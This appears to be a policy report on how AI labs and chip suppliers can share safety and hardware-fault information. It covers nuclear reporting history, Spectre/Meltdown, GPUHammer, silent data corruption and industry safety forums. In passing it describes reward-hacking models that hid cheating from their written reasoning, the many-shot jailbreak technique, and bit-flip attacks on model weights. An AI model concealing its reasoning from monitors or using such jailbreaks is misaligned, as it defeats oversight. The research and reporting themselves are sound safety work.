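B&W had a procedure for complying with Part 21 before the accident. An engineer with a safety concern filled in a form, a manager signed it and specialists evaluated it. A B&W employee told investigators that staff had filed about 20 forms a year, that one in five turned out to be reportable, and that evaluations had no deadline. Kelly and Dunn wrote memos instead of filling in the form, so their warning never entered this process.

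The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980) argued that the lack of adequate operator instructions was itself a defect, which B&W should have evaluated and reported. It also cited the company's handling of the Michelson report and of two missing safety analyses. At $5,000 a day for 115 days, the fine would have been $575,000, but the law capped penalties at $25,000 for any 30-day period, so the NRC proposed $100,000.

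Babcock & Wilcox (1980) denied all four charges but paid the full amount, "for Items 2 and 3 only", meaning the two missing analyses. The company never accepted that it had broken the rule by failing to report Dunn's warning. It retrained its staff, set time limits for evaluations and changed its procedure so that a concern would count whatever form it was first raised in. The NRC considered this an improvement but asked for further changes.

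The agency had fined the plant's owner only $155,000, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #28*, for an accident that cost about a billion dollars. In June 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine to $100,000 per violation and removed the 30-day cap (NRC, 1982). Under the new limits, B&W could have faced a fine of up to $11.5 million for the same 115 days. The owner also sued B&W for not passing on what it knew, and B&W settled in 1983 by offering $37 million in discounts. A supplier today would probably worry more about its customers' lawsuits than about the original fine.

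### How a reporting duty can discourage sharing

The two missing analyses show a less obvious problem with mandatory reporting. In late 1978 Toledo Edison, which ran Davis-Besse, asked B&W whether it could lower the water level in its steam generators. While checking, B&W's engineers noticed that nobody had formally analyzed the plant's existing water level, or a small leak during which the main cooling pumps kept running. Several employees wrote internal memos about this, and some suggested telling neither the NRC nor Toledo Edison.

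The employees gave their reasons in interviews for NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*, an investigation from the end of 1979. They said they had seen no real hazard and feared that the NRC would overreact to a technicality, perhaps by demanding the analyses at once or shutting down plants. They wanted to keep the matter from their customer, Toledo Edison, because plant owners had stricter reporting duties than suppliers, so telling the company would have amounted to telling the NRC. Two of the employees thought Toledo Edison already knew that one of the analyses was missing.

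Dunn, who had tried hard to get the earlier warning out, was among those who saw no danger in either gap. He was mostly right, since B&W's later calculations supported his judgment on both issues. But during the company's more extensive analysis in 1979, which had seemed a formality, engineers unexpectedly found that stopping the cooling pumps partway through a small leak could be dangerous. B&W reported this promptly, and the NRC required all plants with this general type of reactor to stop the pumps at the start of such a leak.

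Compliance with Part 21 remained patchy decades later. Agency staff found 24 event reports in ten months that seemed to involve defects plant operators had not reported under the rule, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011). Companies running at least 28% of US reactors did not normally report a defect unless it had caused an event that a separate rule required them to report. The NRC had not fined an operator for failing to report a defect in at least eight years. The audit mainly covered plant operators, so suppliers may have done better, but it suggests that unclear guidance and weak enforcement can undermine even a detailed legal duty.

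### What INPO added

US nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident. All operators of US nuclear plants joined, and reactor suppliers can also take part. INPO collects reports of problems from plants, picks out those that matter to other plants and sends its members recommendations. Its inspectors visit each plant roughly every two years and check, among other things, whether it has acted on the recommendations. This fixes the problem that held up Dunn's warning, because an organization outside the supplier is responsible for deciding who needs to know and for following up.

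INPO's members have a strong reason to cooperate because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, as the sociologist Joseph Rees described in his 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO also puts pressure on members. It gives each plant a confidential rating and presents the results to the assembled chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. After the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO's president criticized management directly to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

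Plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. In 2010, James Ellis, then its chief executive, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none.

Researchers can't easily tell how much of this improvement came from sharing information, because every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no nonmembers for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and plants improved their control rooms and trained operators on better simulators. Later changes in ownership mattered too. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that reactors produced about 10% more electricity relative to their capacity after deregulation and sale to independent companies, mainly because outages became shorter. INPO membership can't explain this difference, since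 the comparison plants were also members.

Membership didn't prevent every serious lapse either. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC fined the plant's owner $5.45 million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. INPO and the NRC had warned the industry about this kind of corrosion years earlier, but the owner failed to act on the warnings.

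The deregulation of American electricity markets tested whether nuclear plant owners would keep sharing safety information once they competed. When utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most were regional monopolies and lost no business by helping each other. From the late 1990s, many reactors sold power in competitive markets, and their owners still stayed in INPO. Catherine Hausman (2014) found no sign that safety got worse at plants that changed owners, and some measures improved. But a company that learns about a faulty valve at another plant can't use that knowledge to take the plant's customers. AI labs have more to lose by sharing, because some of their safety knowledge would also help a rival build a better model.

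### Who learned about Spectre and Meltdown first

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in how modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and starting on them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A malicious program can measure how quickly the processor retrieves different pieces of data and use this to work out information it has no right to read. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre affected nearly all modern ones. Cloud providers were especially exposed because they often run programs from several customers on the same machine.

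Project Zero, a security team at Google, reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The team normally gives companies 90 days before it publishes, but it extended the deadline to January 9, 2018, after talking to the companies working on fixes. The period when only those fixing a flaw may know about it is called an embargo.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Project Zero tells the chip makers |
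| Around the end of August 2017 | The usual 90-day deadline passes |
| By December 2017 | A core group has developed fixes, and Intel has told selected computer makers and cloud providers |
| January 2, 2018 | The Register reports that Intel's processors have a serious flaw |
| January 3, 2018 | Google publishes the details, and the US government learns of the flaws |
| January 9, 2018 | The planned date of disclosure |
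| January 22, 2018 | Intel asks customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it makes some computers restart |

Companies that heard about the flaws early included Microsoft, Amazon and two Chinese firms, the computer maker Lenovo and the cloud provider Alibaba, according to Digital Trends. Google, which had a large cloud business to protect, knew because its own team had found the flaws. On the day the flaws became public, Amazon said that all but a few percent of its rented servers were already protected.

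Smaller cloud providers learned about the flaws from the news. DigitalOcean complained that Intel's "strict embargo" had limited its ability to understand how the flaws might affect its customers. TechCrunch reported that several of these competing companies, including Packet and Scaleway, set up a shared chat channel to exchange patches and test results. For several weeks, the largest cloud companies could tell worried customers that most of their systems were safe, while smaller rivals were still testing fixes.

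The US government also learned about the flaws late. US-CERT, the federal team that responded to computer emergencies, and CERT/CC, a university center that coordinates work on software flaws, both found out on January 3. Intel had planned to brief governments before January 9, but news of the flaws came out first. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it had let the chip makers decide whether to tell the government, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*.

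A House committee asked Intel and six other companies who had proposed the embargo and whether anyone had considered its effects on hospitals, power companies and other technology firms, SecurityWeek reported. The companies' answers became public in February. At a Senate hearing that July, Senator Bill Nelson criticized the chip makers for waiting six months to tell the Department of Homeland Security about the flaws. Some critics particularly objected that Chinese companies had heard before the US government, because the Chinese government might have learned of the flaws from them. There is no public evidence that it did, or that anyone exploited the flaws before January 2018.

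### Did the small circle work?

Intel (2018) defended the embargo in its reply to Congress. It said it had told only companies that could help protect users, and that telling more companies would have raised the risk of a leak without producing fixes any sooner. It thought the risk to industrial control systems was low because most don't run unfamiliar software.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of companies that know a secret, which supports Intel's concern. If each company has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten companies and 63% with a hundred. Attackers can also exploit a leaked flaw immediately, before defenders have a fix.

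But Intel's argument was about developing fixes, while smaller cloud providers mainly needed time to test and install them. Senator John Thune and Representative Greg Walden told CERT/CC that failing to give timely notice to companies that must test patches extensively can "significantly increase the risks", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*.

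Telling so few companies may also have made the fixes worse. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a lead developer of the Linux operating system, said in August 2018 that Intel had worked separately with the companies that distribute Linux and had not let them talk to each other. Each therefore developed its own fixes, and nobody was preparing fixes for people whose version of Linux came from outside that group. The unexpected restarts in January also suggest that Intel's fix needed more testing, although they could have happened even if Intel had told more companies.

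The repair work revealed the secret. Linux developers write code in public, and observers noticed them rushing through a major change with little explanation, even though it slowed computers down. In late December an AMD engineer wrote publicly that his company's chips did not need the change, and hinted at why. Excluding small cloud providers did not prevent the leak. Several other groups of researchers also found the flaws independently during 2017, so attackers could have done the same while most of the industry was unaware.

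### What later rules changed

The Linux developers published their own procedure for hardware flaws in 2019. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*, a company reports a flaw to a small security team, which picks the developers best able to fix it. These developers promise to keep the flaw secret but sign no non-disclosure agreements. Anyone who breaks the promise loses access to information about that flaw and all future ones.

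The procedure addresses the main complaints about Spectre and Meltdown:

- The reporting company should provide a list of everyone who knows about the flaw or should know, so that they can work together.
- Developers can bring in other experts at any time. If the reporting company has a compelling reason to object, it must say so within five working days.
- The embargo should last only as long as the technical work requires, and nobody should extend it to suit a conference talk.
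- Everyone outside the group gets the fix at the same moment.

Some companies apparently saw the group as a way to get advance notice. Kees Cook, a Linux developer, wrote in October 2023 that there had been "a repeated misunderstanding" about the group's purpose, and proposed wording to clarify that it coordinated only fixes.

Many of these developers work for companies that have a stake in the outcome. The rules forbid them from discussing a flaw outside the group or testing fixes on their employers' shared computers. Broadcom's firewall limits use in a similar way. But the procedure can't make a chip maker treat its customers equally, so Intel can still brief a large cloud provider months before a small one. The documentation names contacts at Intel, AMD, Arm and other companies for questions about the process, but none at Nvidia.

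Governments have since begun requiring companies to report flaws to them early. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. That December, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because Alibaba had not promptly reported a serious flaw it found in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. A chip maker that gives a Chinese company early notice of a flaw now has to expect that the government may learn of it too. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act set a 24-hour reporting deadline from September 2026, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so it would not have applied to Spectre or Meltdown during the embargo.

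### How far the cases fit AI

Both cases apply well to faults in AI chips, where a supplier learns about a problem from one lab and has to decide how to tell the others, but less well to research.

Dunn's warning was easy to separate from B&W's trade secrets. An operator could follow his rule without knowing how B&W designed reactors, and reading it would not have helped a competitor build a better reactor. Some AI research produces similar warnings. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalized a model for thinking about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its written reasoning. They advised other developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on models' reasoning. Any lab can follow that advice without learning how OpenAI builds its models, and because OpenAI published it, no supplier had to pass it on.

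Other warnings are hard to give without revealing a valuable method. Suppose a lab finds that a new training technique makes its models much more capable but also more deceptive. If the lab warns rivals to avoid the technique, it also reveals that the technique improves capabilities. It could describe only the deceptive behavior and how to test for it, but that would be less useful to a rival about to use the same technique.

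A law modeled on Part 21 could therefore require a chip supplier to report defects in its chips, but it would not cover most research methods, because they have no specification to compare them with. Part 21 also exempts suppliers of ordinary commercial products. Whoever approves those products for safety-related use must check them and report defects instead. Most AI chips would probably fall under a similar exemption. A chip that a supplier designs for one lab, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, would be easier to include but has fewer buyers to warn.

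The case of the B&W employees who wanted to keep Toledo Edison uninformed also suggests that a chip supplier may hesitate to raise a minor concern with a lab if labs have to report safety concerns to a regulator and suppliers don't. Giving both the same duty to report would remove this reason for silence.

An embargo suits a security flaw because the secret is worth little once everyone has installed the fix. With a research method, no similar event marks when a supplier should stop keeping it secret. Companies that know about a flaw also have a reason to keep quiet, since a leak would expose their own systems to attack, whereas a lab that hears about a rival's training method gains by quietly using it.

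Early notice could also matter more in AI than it did in cloud computing, where it mainly gave Amazon and Microsoft time to protect their customers. The chip makers heard about these flaws seven months early. A lab that heard about a major training method that early could gain a lead more than twice as long as the three months that Epoch AI measured between closed and open models.

Intel's argument for telling few people is in one respect stronger for research, because a lab doesn't need dozens of companies to install its method and can often share it with only a few engineers at one supplier. The lab could also follow the Linux rule about listing everyone who knows, by asking the supplier to name each employee who has seen its plans and the other customers they work with. The list would not stop an engineer from using what they had learned, but it would give the lab somewhere to start investigating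 if a rival later adopted the same idea.

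## Engineering reports on sharing hardware faults without sharing research

A lab can limit what its chip supplier learns by reporting a fault without the research that exposed it. The supplier needs to see the chip or its software fail, and the failure often involves one small operation that many programs use. Engineers' write-ups are better evidence on this point than contracts or press releases because they describe what people handed over in particular cases, but they cover only the faults that someone chose to publish.

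### What researchers told Nvidia about GPUHammer

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Reading the same row of memory repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it in the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.

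The three University of Toronto researchers tested an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. They assumed that an attacker and a victim took turns on the same GPU and that its error correction was off. They found eight bits they could flip and used some of them to attack five well-known image-recognition models. In the worst of 50 attempts on each model, flipping one bit cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%.

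One bit can do this much damage because of how the models stored numbers. Five of the 16 bits in each number held the exponent, which sets the number's size. Changing the highest of these five from 0 to 1 multiplies a small number by 2^16, or 65,536. A parameter of 0.01 becomes about 655 and far outweighs the other values in the calculation. Flips in the bits that held the number's digits had almost no effect on accuracy.

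The researchers found no flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, one of them the A100, a data center chip with a different type of memory. Their result therefore provides little evidence about the chips that frontier labs use to train their models.

The researchers reported the flaw to Nvidia on January 15, 2025, and sent it test code and a draft of their paper. They later told the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia asked for an embargo until August 12, almost seven months after the report, and the researchers held back their code until then. Everything they sent concerned Nvidia's chip and publicly available models, so a lab that had found the same flaw could have reported it without mentioning its own models. Nvidia had more to lose, because the researchers had worked out details of its memory layout that it keeps secret.

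Nvidia published a security notice in July 2025, according to the GPUHammer website. The notice advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. ECC stores extra check bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit and detect two. On an A6000, it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%, according to Lin and his coauthors. At the upper end, a customer has to pay for about 11 GPUs to do the work that 10 did before.

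About a year later, *GPUThor* (2026) described an attack that defeated ECC by causing up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on GPUs. By then, other researchers had used flips in GPU memory to take control of a whole computer. Nvidia updated its guidance in August 2026, according to OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power among scientists. OSG also noted that the attack had no CVE number, the label companies use to track known flaws, so an operator that watches only the CVE list could miss it.

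### Chips that return wrong answers

A chip can also make errors when no one is attacking it. In silent data corruption, it returns a wrong answer without signaling an error, so the software continues as if the answer were right. Meta (2025) attributes these errors largely to defects in the silicon and says engineers need costly monitoring to trace them to a particular device.

These errors are rare on any one chip but common in a large cluster. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) collects published figures from Meta and Google. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on training at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

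| Operator | What it reported | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Six interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs | One per 3.5 million GPU-hours |
| Google | An estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini | Unknown, because Google did not give the number of chips |
| ByteDance | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours | One per 1.9 million GPU-hours |

Meta's rate is probably lower because Meta counted only errors that stopped the job. Most of ByteDance's incidents set off no alarm in the training software. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 19 hours.

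Some of the most harmful errors are hard to notice. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations while training small language models. Corrupting the step that decides which earlier words a model attends to barely changed its prediction errors at the time, but left the largest difference at the end of training. Corrupting several other steps caused bigger disturbances that later training mostly repaired. The study measured only prediction errors, so we don't yet know whether silent corruption can weaken a model's honesty or its refusals.

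Engineers usually suspect their own code before the hardware, so they may spend days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten ByteDance training runs that started from the same saved model. The prediction error jumped in at least six of them, each time at a different point, while others ran normally. A software bug would typically have struck at the same point in each run.

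Zheng and colleagues also studied 23 defective GPUs and found that testing before installation had caught only a quarter of the problems. Another 40% appeared about a year after installation. ByteDance could see when the chips began to fail but needed the vendor's knowledge of the circuits to suggest why. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance.

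Chip makers and operators work on the problem together through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops data center hardware. The committee that helped choose which university research the group would fund included AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to *OCP's Server Resilience Initiative SDC Academic Research Awards Announced*. Experts from Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft also helped write a paper on the subject, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), by researchers from Harvard and Amazon, compares training on healthy machines with training on faulty ones that an operator had taken out of service.

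All seven companies on the committee design processors, and several compete directly. Cooperating on hardware faults is easier than cooperating on AI research because knowing how chips fail doesn't help a rival train a better model. A supplier might still hesitate to share its failure rates, since customers could use them to compare brands.

### How Anthropic traced a bug to Google's compiler

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company eventually found three overlapping bugs. Anthropic had caused two of them. It had sent some requests to the wrong servers, and it had misconfigured other servers so that an answer in English could include Thai characters. The third bug was in the compiler for Google's TPUs.

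Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and choosing among the most likely ones. On TPUs it used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but can make small mistakes among the unlikely ones. The compiler bug sometimes made this operation return completely wrong tokens. A patch Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding the bug. Anthropic removed the patch in August because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause.

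The failure came and went depending on how many requests the chips handled together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The short program they eventually sent to Google gave the right answer on an ordinary processor but the wrong one on a TPU.

Anthropic switched Claude to an exact, slightly less efficient version of the operation without waiting for Google to repair the compiler. This protected Claude's users, but any other TPU customer using the approximate version still needed Google's repair. A lab that reports a fault like this therefore helps its competitors' models work correctly, and gives up almost nothing by doing so.

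The public postmortem revealed more about Claude than Google needed to know. It disclosed which number formats Claude used, typical cutoffs for choosing tokens, and that each model ran across tens of chips or more. A rival would gain little from these details, but they show that explaining a bug can reveal more than sharing a program that triggers it.

### Cutting a fault down to a small test

Engineers call the smallest program that still triggers a fault a minimal reproducer. They can build one roughly as follows:

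1. Make the failure repeatable by fixing the random numbers, the inputs and the order of operations. Two healthy runs should then give exactly the same results.
2. Run the same calculation on a healthy chip, or on another type of processor, to get a trusted answer.
3. Find the first operation whose result is wrong. Engineers can compare the two runs at the halfway point, then halfway through the part that contains the error, and so on. With 1,000 operations, this takes about ten comparisons.
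4. Run that operation alone, with the inputs it had when it failed.
5. Replace the inputs with made-up numbers and check that it still fails.
6. Shrink the inputs, use fewer chips and delete the surrounding code, testing after each change. If the failure disappears, undo the last change.
7. Send the supplier the program, the chip and software versions, and both the right and the wrong answer.

The final program contains no model, user data or training method. For a top-k fault, it might simply select the two largest of the scores 9, 7, 4 and 1. If the chip returns 4 and 1, the supplier can see the mistake without knowing what the scores meant.

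Much of this work can be automated. In 2002 Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt published a method that repeatedly deletes parts of an input and keeps whatever still causes the failure. It reduced an 896-line web page that crashed a browser to the single line responsible.

Even a small test can contain clues about a lab's models. If the test shows an operation failing on matrices with 16,384 columns, the supplier may guess that the lab has a model with layers of that width. The lab can look for another size that also fails. If there isn't one, it has to decide whether the repair is worth revealing the number, and for most faults it probably is.

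### When a small test isn't enough

Silent corruption often disappears when engineers replace the real inputs with made-up ones. On one faulty GPU at ByteDance, Lei and his coauthors found that matrix multiplication went wrong only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. They also trained a small language model on that GPU 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went visibly wrong. If the true rate was one in 50, engineers would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. The rarest fault in Zheng and colleagues' sample appeared once in 100 million replays.

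Zheng and colleagues concluded that reliable diagnosis requires the exact model, saved parameters, workload and data that triggered the failure, all of which a lab would want to keep from its supplier. Generic stress tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues report that Nvidia's own diagnostic tool catches about 70% of defective GPUs but can take more than eight hours to find one. These are different tests, but both leave many defective GPUs in service.

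ByteDance diagnoses hardware faults itself. Its system splits the cluster to run two copies of the same job, feeds them identical data and compares short fingerprints of their results. Once it has found the group of chips where the results first differ, training resumes without them, and engineers search that group for the faulty GPU. The system has dealt with 40 incidents. A lab with a tool like this can send the supplier the faulty chip without sharing its model.

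Labs can also catch many errors as they happen. Lei and colleagues' monitoring slowed training by 0.86%. Xia and colleagues' protection increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%, although they tested it only on two small models. All these tools take skilled engineers to build. A smaller lab without them may have to let the supplier's staff examine the real job, so keeping research secret is probably harder for small labs than for large ones.

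Some faults appear only when thousands of chips exchange data at once, so smaller tests miss them. A lab can instead write an artificial job that copies the real job's pattern of computation and data traffic but trains nothing useful. Meta uses artificial workloads in a similar way to make intermittent faults easier to reproduce. The artificial job still gives the supplier an idea of how large the training run is and how the lab divides its model among chips. If the artificial job runs without errors, the supplier's engineers may need to watch the real one.

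Requesting a new chip feature without sharing research is even harder, because there is no fault to report. Suppose a lab wants future chips to copy out a model's internal signals as it writes, so that a second program can check them for signs of deception. The lab can send a benchmark that copies the same amount of data and shows how much this slows current chips. But before giving up space on the chip, the supplier will want to know whether customers will still need the feature in three years. The lab's most persuasive evidence is its research showing that the monitoring works.

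The lab might be willing to publish that evidence, since everyone would be safer if its rivals had better monitoring. It would be much less willing to explain a feature that speeds up an unpublished training method. Small tests therefore work well for separating safety from capability research when a lab wants a fault repaired, but they work poorly when it wants a new feature.

### What confidential computing hides, and from whom

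A lab that rents chips must load its models onto machines that another company runs. Confidential computing uses hardware features to stop that company from reading the lab's data or models. With Nvidia's data center GPUs, the lab's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the main processor encrypts, and data travels to the GPU in encrypted form. The GPU signs a report on its identity and software with a secret key built into the chip. The lab checks this report and only then sends the key that decrypts its model.

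Nvidia's version also gives each customer at least one whole GPU. Lin and colleagues note that this would have blocked their attack on another customer's model, because that attack required both customers' data to be in the same part of the memory.

The operator can still see how many chips the lab uses, when they are busy and how much data goes in and out. Encryption doesn't hide the size of a file, so the operator can also estimate roughly how many parameters a model has. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that they could often identify the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data packets alone.

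Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to learn more. In October 2025, American academics described an attack, TEE.fail, that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors that support confidential computing. They also showed that the attack undermined the checks customers run on Nvidia's GPUs. Cloud companies control who enters their data centers, so the attack matters most to a lab that distrusts its cloud company.

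Customers also have to trust the chip's designer, because checks on the rest of the system depend on the chip's built-in key and software. When Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft, confidential computing can protect its models from Microsoft as long as Nvidia's design is sound. When it rents TPUs from Google, Google both designs and operates the chips, and it also trains competing models. Confidential computing on TPUs could still stop an individual Google employee from looking at Claude, but Anthropic would need outside experts to check Google's design before relying on it to protect Claude from Google as a whole.

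Confidential computing can make faults harder to fix. Nvidia turns off its GPUs' performance counters in confidential computing mode because they could leak information, and its separate debugging mode lacks the full protection. An engineer who suspects a hardware fault may therefore have to reproduce it outside the protected system. Confidential computing also doesn't help with co-design. It hides a model while the model runs, but a lab that wants a better chip has to tell the supplier something about models the lab hasn't built yet.

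### Project Glasswing gave suppliers an unreleased model

In April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave selected organizations, including several chip suppliers, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use to find flaws in their own products. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Amazon's cloud business, Broadcom, Google and Nvidia were launch partners, along with Microsoft, Apple and others. The announcement did not name AMD, although more than 40 organizations besides the launch partners also received access.

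Partners had to use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic promised the project up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They also agreed to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", so each company could keep its own flaws private. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations, including some hardware companies, would join once they met its security requirements. In October Anthropic moved existing members into a permanent program with three levels of access.

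Amazon and Google could thus try out an unreleased model from Anthropic, a competitor, and see what it could do, but not how Anthropic had trained it. Other labs could probably learn almost as much about how the model compared with its rivals from the test scores Anthropic had published. Suppliers took a risk too, since a company that scans its code through Anthropic's own service has to send that code to Anthropic.

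The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. For example, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The update names no flaw that Nvidia, Broadcom, Amazon or Google found or fixed in its chips or chip software.

On September 30, 2026, Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU drivers and related programs, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). At least 63 were of high severity. There is no public evidence that Mythos found any of them, and Nvidia has many other ways to find flaws.

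More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By late May, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details. Anthropic said it was withholding details so that attackers couldn't use them before users had installed the fixes. It also said that many maintainers were overwhelmed and some had asked it to slow down.

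Fixes were still scarce five months into the project, when the security firm VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts* counted 202 flaws marked as fixed and 2,096 more that Anthropic had reported. False alarms don't seem to be the main reason, because reviewers had confirmed about 90% of the 1,752 findings they checked by May.

Chip suppliers may be better than volunteers at fixing faults, since they employ people to repair their own code. A fix to Nvidia's drivers would protect every lab that uses its GPUs, including Anthropic's competitors, and Nvidia could write it without learning anything about how Claude works.

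## Safety-sharing schemes and the limits set by competition law

Anthropic runs Project Glasswing and chooses who takes part. AI companies have also set up joint schemes to exchange safety information, and some chip suppliers belong to them. Competition law limits these schemes because rivals that meet to discuss safety could use the same meetings to coordinate their products or release dates.

### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

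The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that several leading AI companies founded in 2023 to work on the safety of their most capable models. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing something it should refuse.
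- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind the attempts and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

The forum's members are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google and Amazon also supply chips to other labs, so a lab that reports a jailbreak to the forum may be telling its own suppliers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were not listed as members in May 2026. The agreement covers flaws in models and not in chips, which limits the effect of their absence. A lab that finds a hardware fault still has to report it to the supplier directly.

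Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use shared information only for safety and security. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, detecting attacks and training a model on artificial examples to close a known safety gap. The forum doesn't mention an outside monitor like the one that checked Broadcom's firewall.

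Limiting how labs may use shared information works well for a jailbreak, which has few other uses, but less well for a capability of concern. Suppose a lab tells the others that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks by itself. The others can prepare their defenses, but they also learn that a rival has a much stronger model. In a close race, that news might lead them to work faster or take fewer precautions, and it would be hard to prove that the warning was the reason.

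Outsiders know little about what members have shared. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used shared information to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the forum said sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not say how many reports members had exchanged, which companies had contributed or what had changed as a result.

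Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a jailbreak that works on several models is dangerous until every developer has dealt with it. But the forum could still publish the number of reports and how quickly members acted on them, since these figures would not help an attacker. Anthropic publishes such counts for Glasswing, which let VulnCheck work out that few of the flaws had fixes.

Labs can usefully tell each other about attacks on their models. One example is many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published in April 2024. A user fills a long prompt with up to 256 invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Anthropic said it had told other AI developers about the attack before publishing it. They could test their own models for the weakness without learning anything about how Anthropic trained Claude.

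Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about distillation by Chinese competitors. The forum's brief of the following month doesn't mention this. Stopping distillation may keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, but it also protects the labs' revenue. Each lab can use a list of suspicious accounts to decide for itself whom to block, but an agreement to refuse the same customers would be closer to a group boycott, which competition law often prohibits.

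The forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier AI developers. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a legal duty to report what they share. Some employees of Babcock & Wilcox wanted to keep their customer uninformed for a similar reason.

### Nvidia's alliance and the White House accord

Nvidia launched its own scheme, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July 2026. More than 30 companies joined at the start, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not (Uko 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). By October the alliance had about 120 partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Intel.

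Partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance publish finished security tools for anyone to use. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the first contributions. Nvidia offered open models, data and a research framework that makes the behavior of AI agents easier to test and trace. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, contributed a file format for model weights that can't secretly run code on the user's computer.

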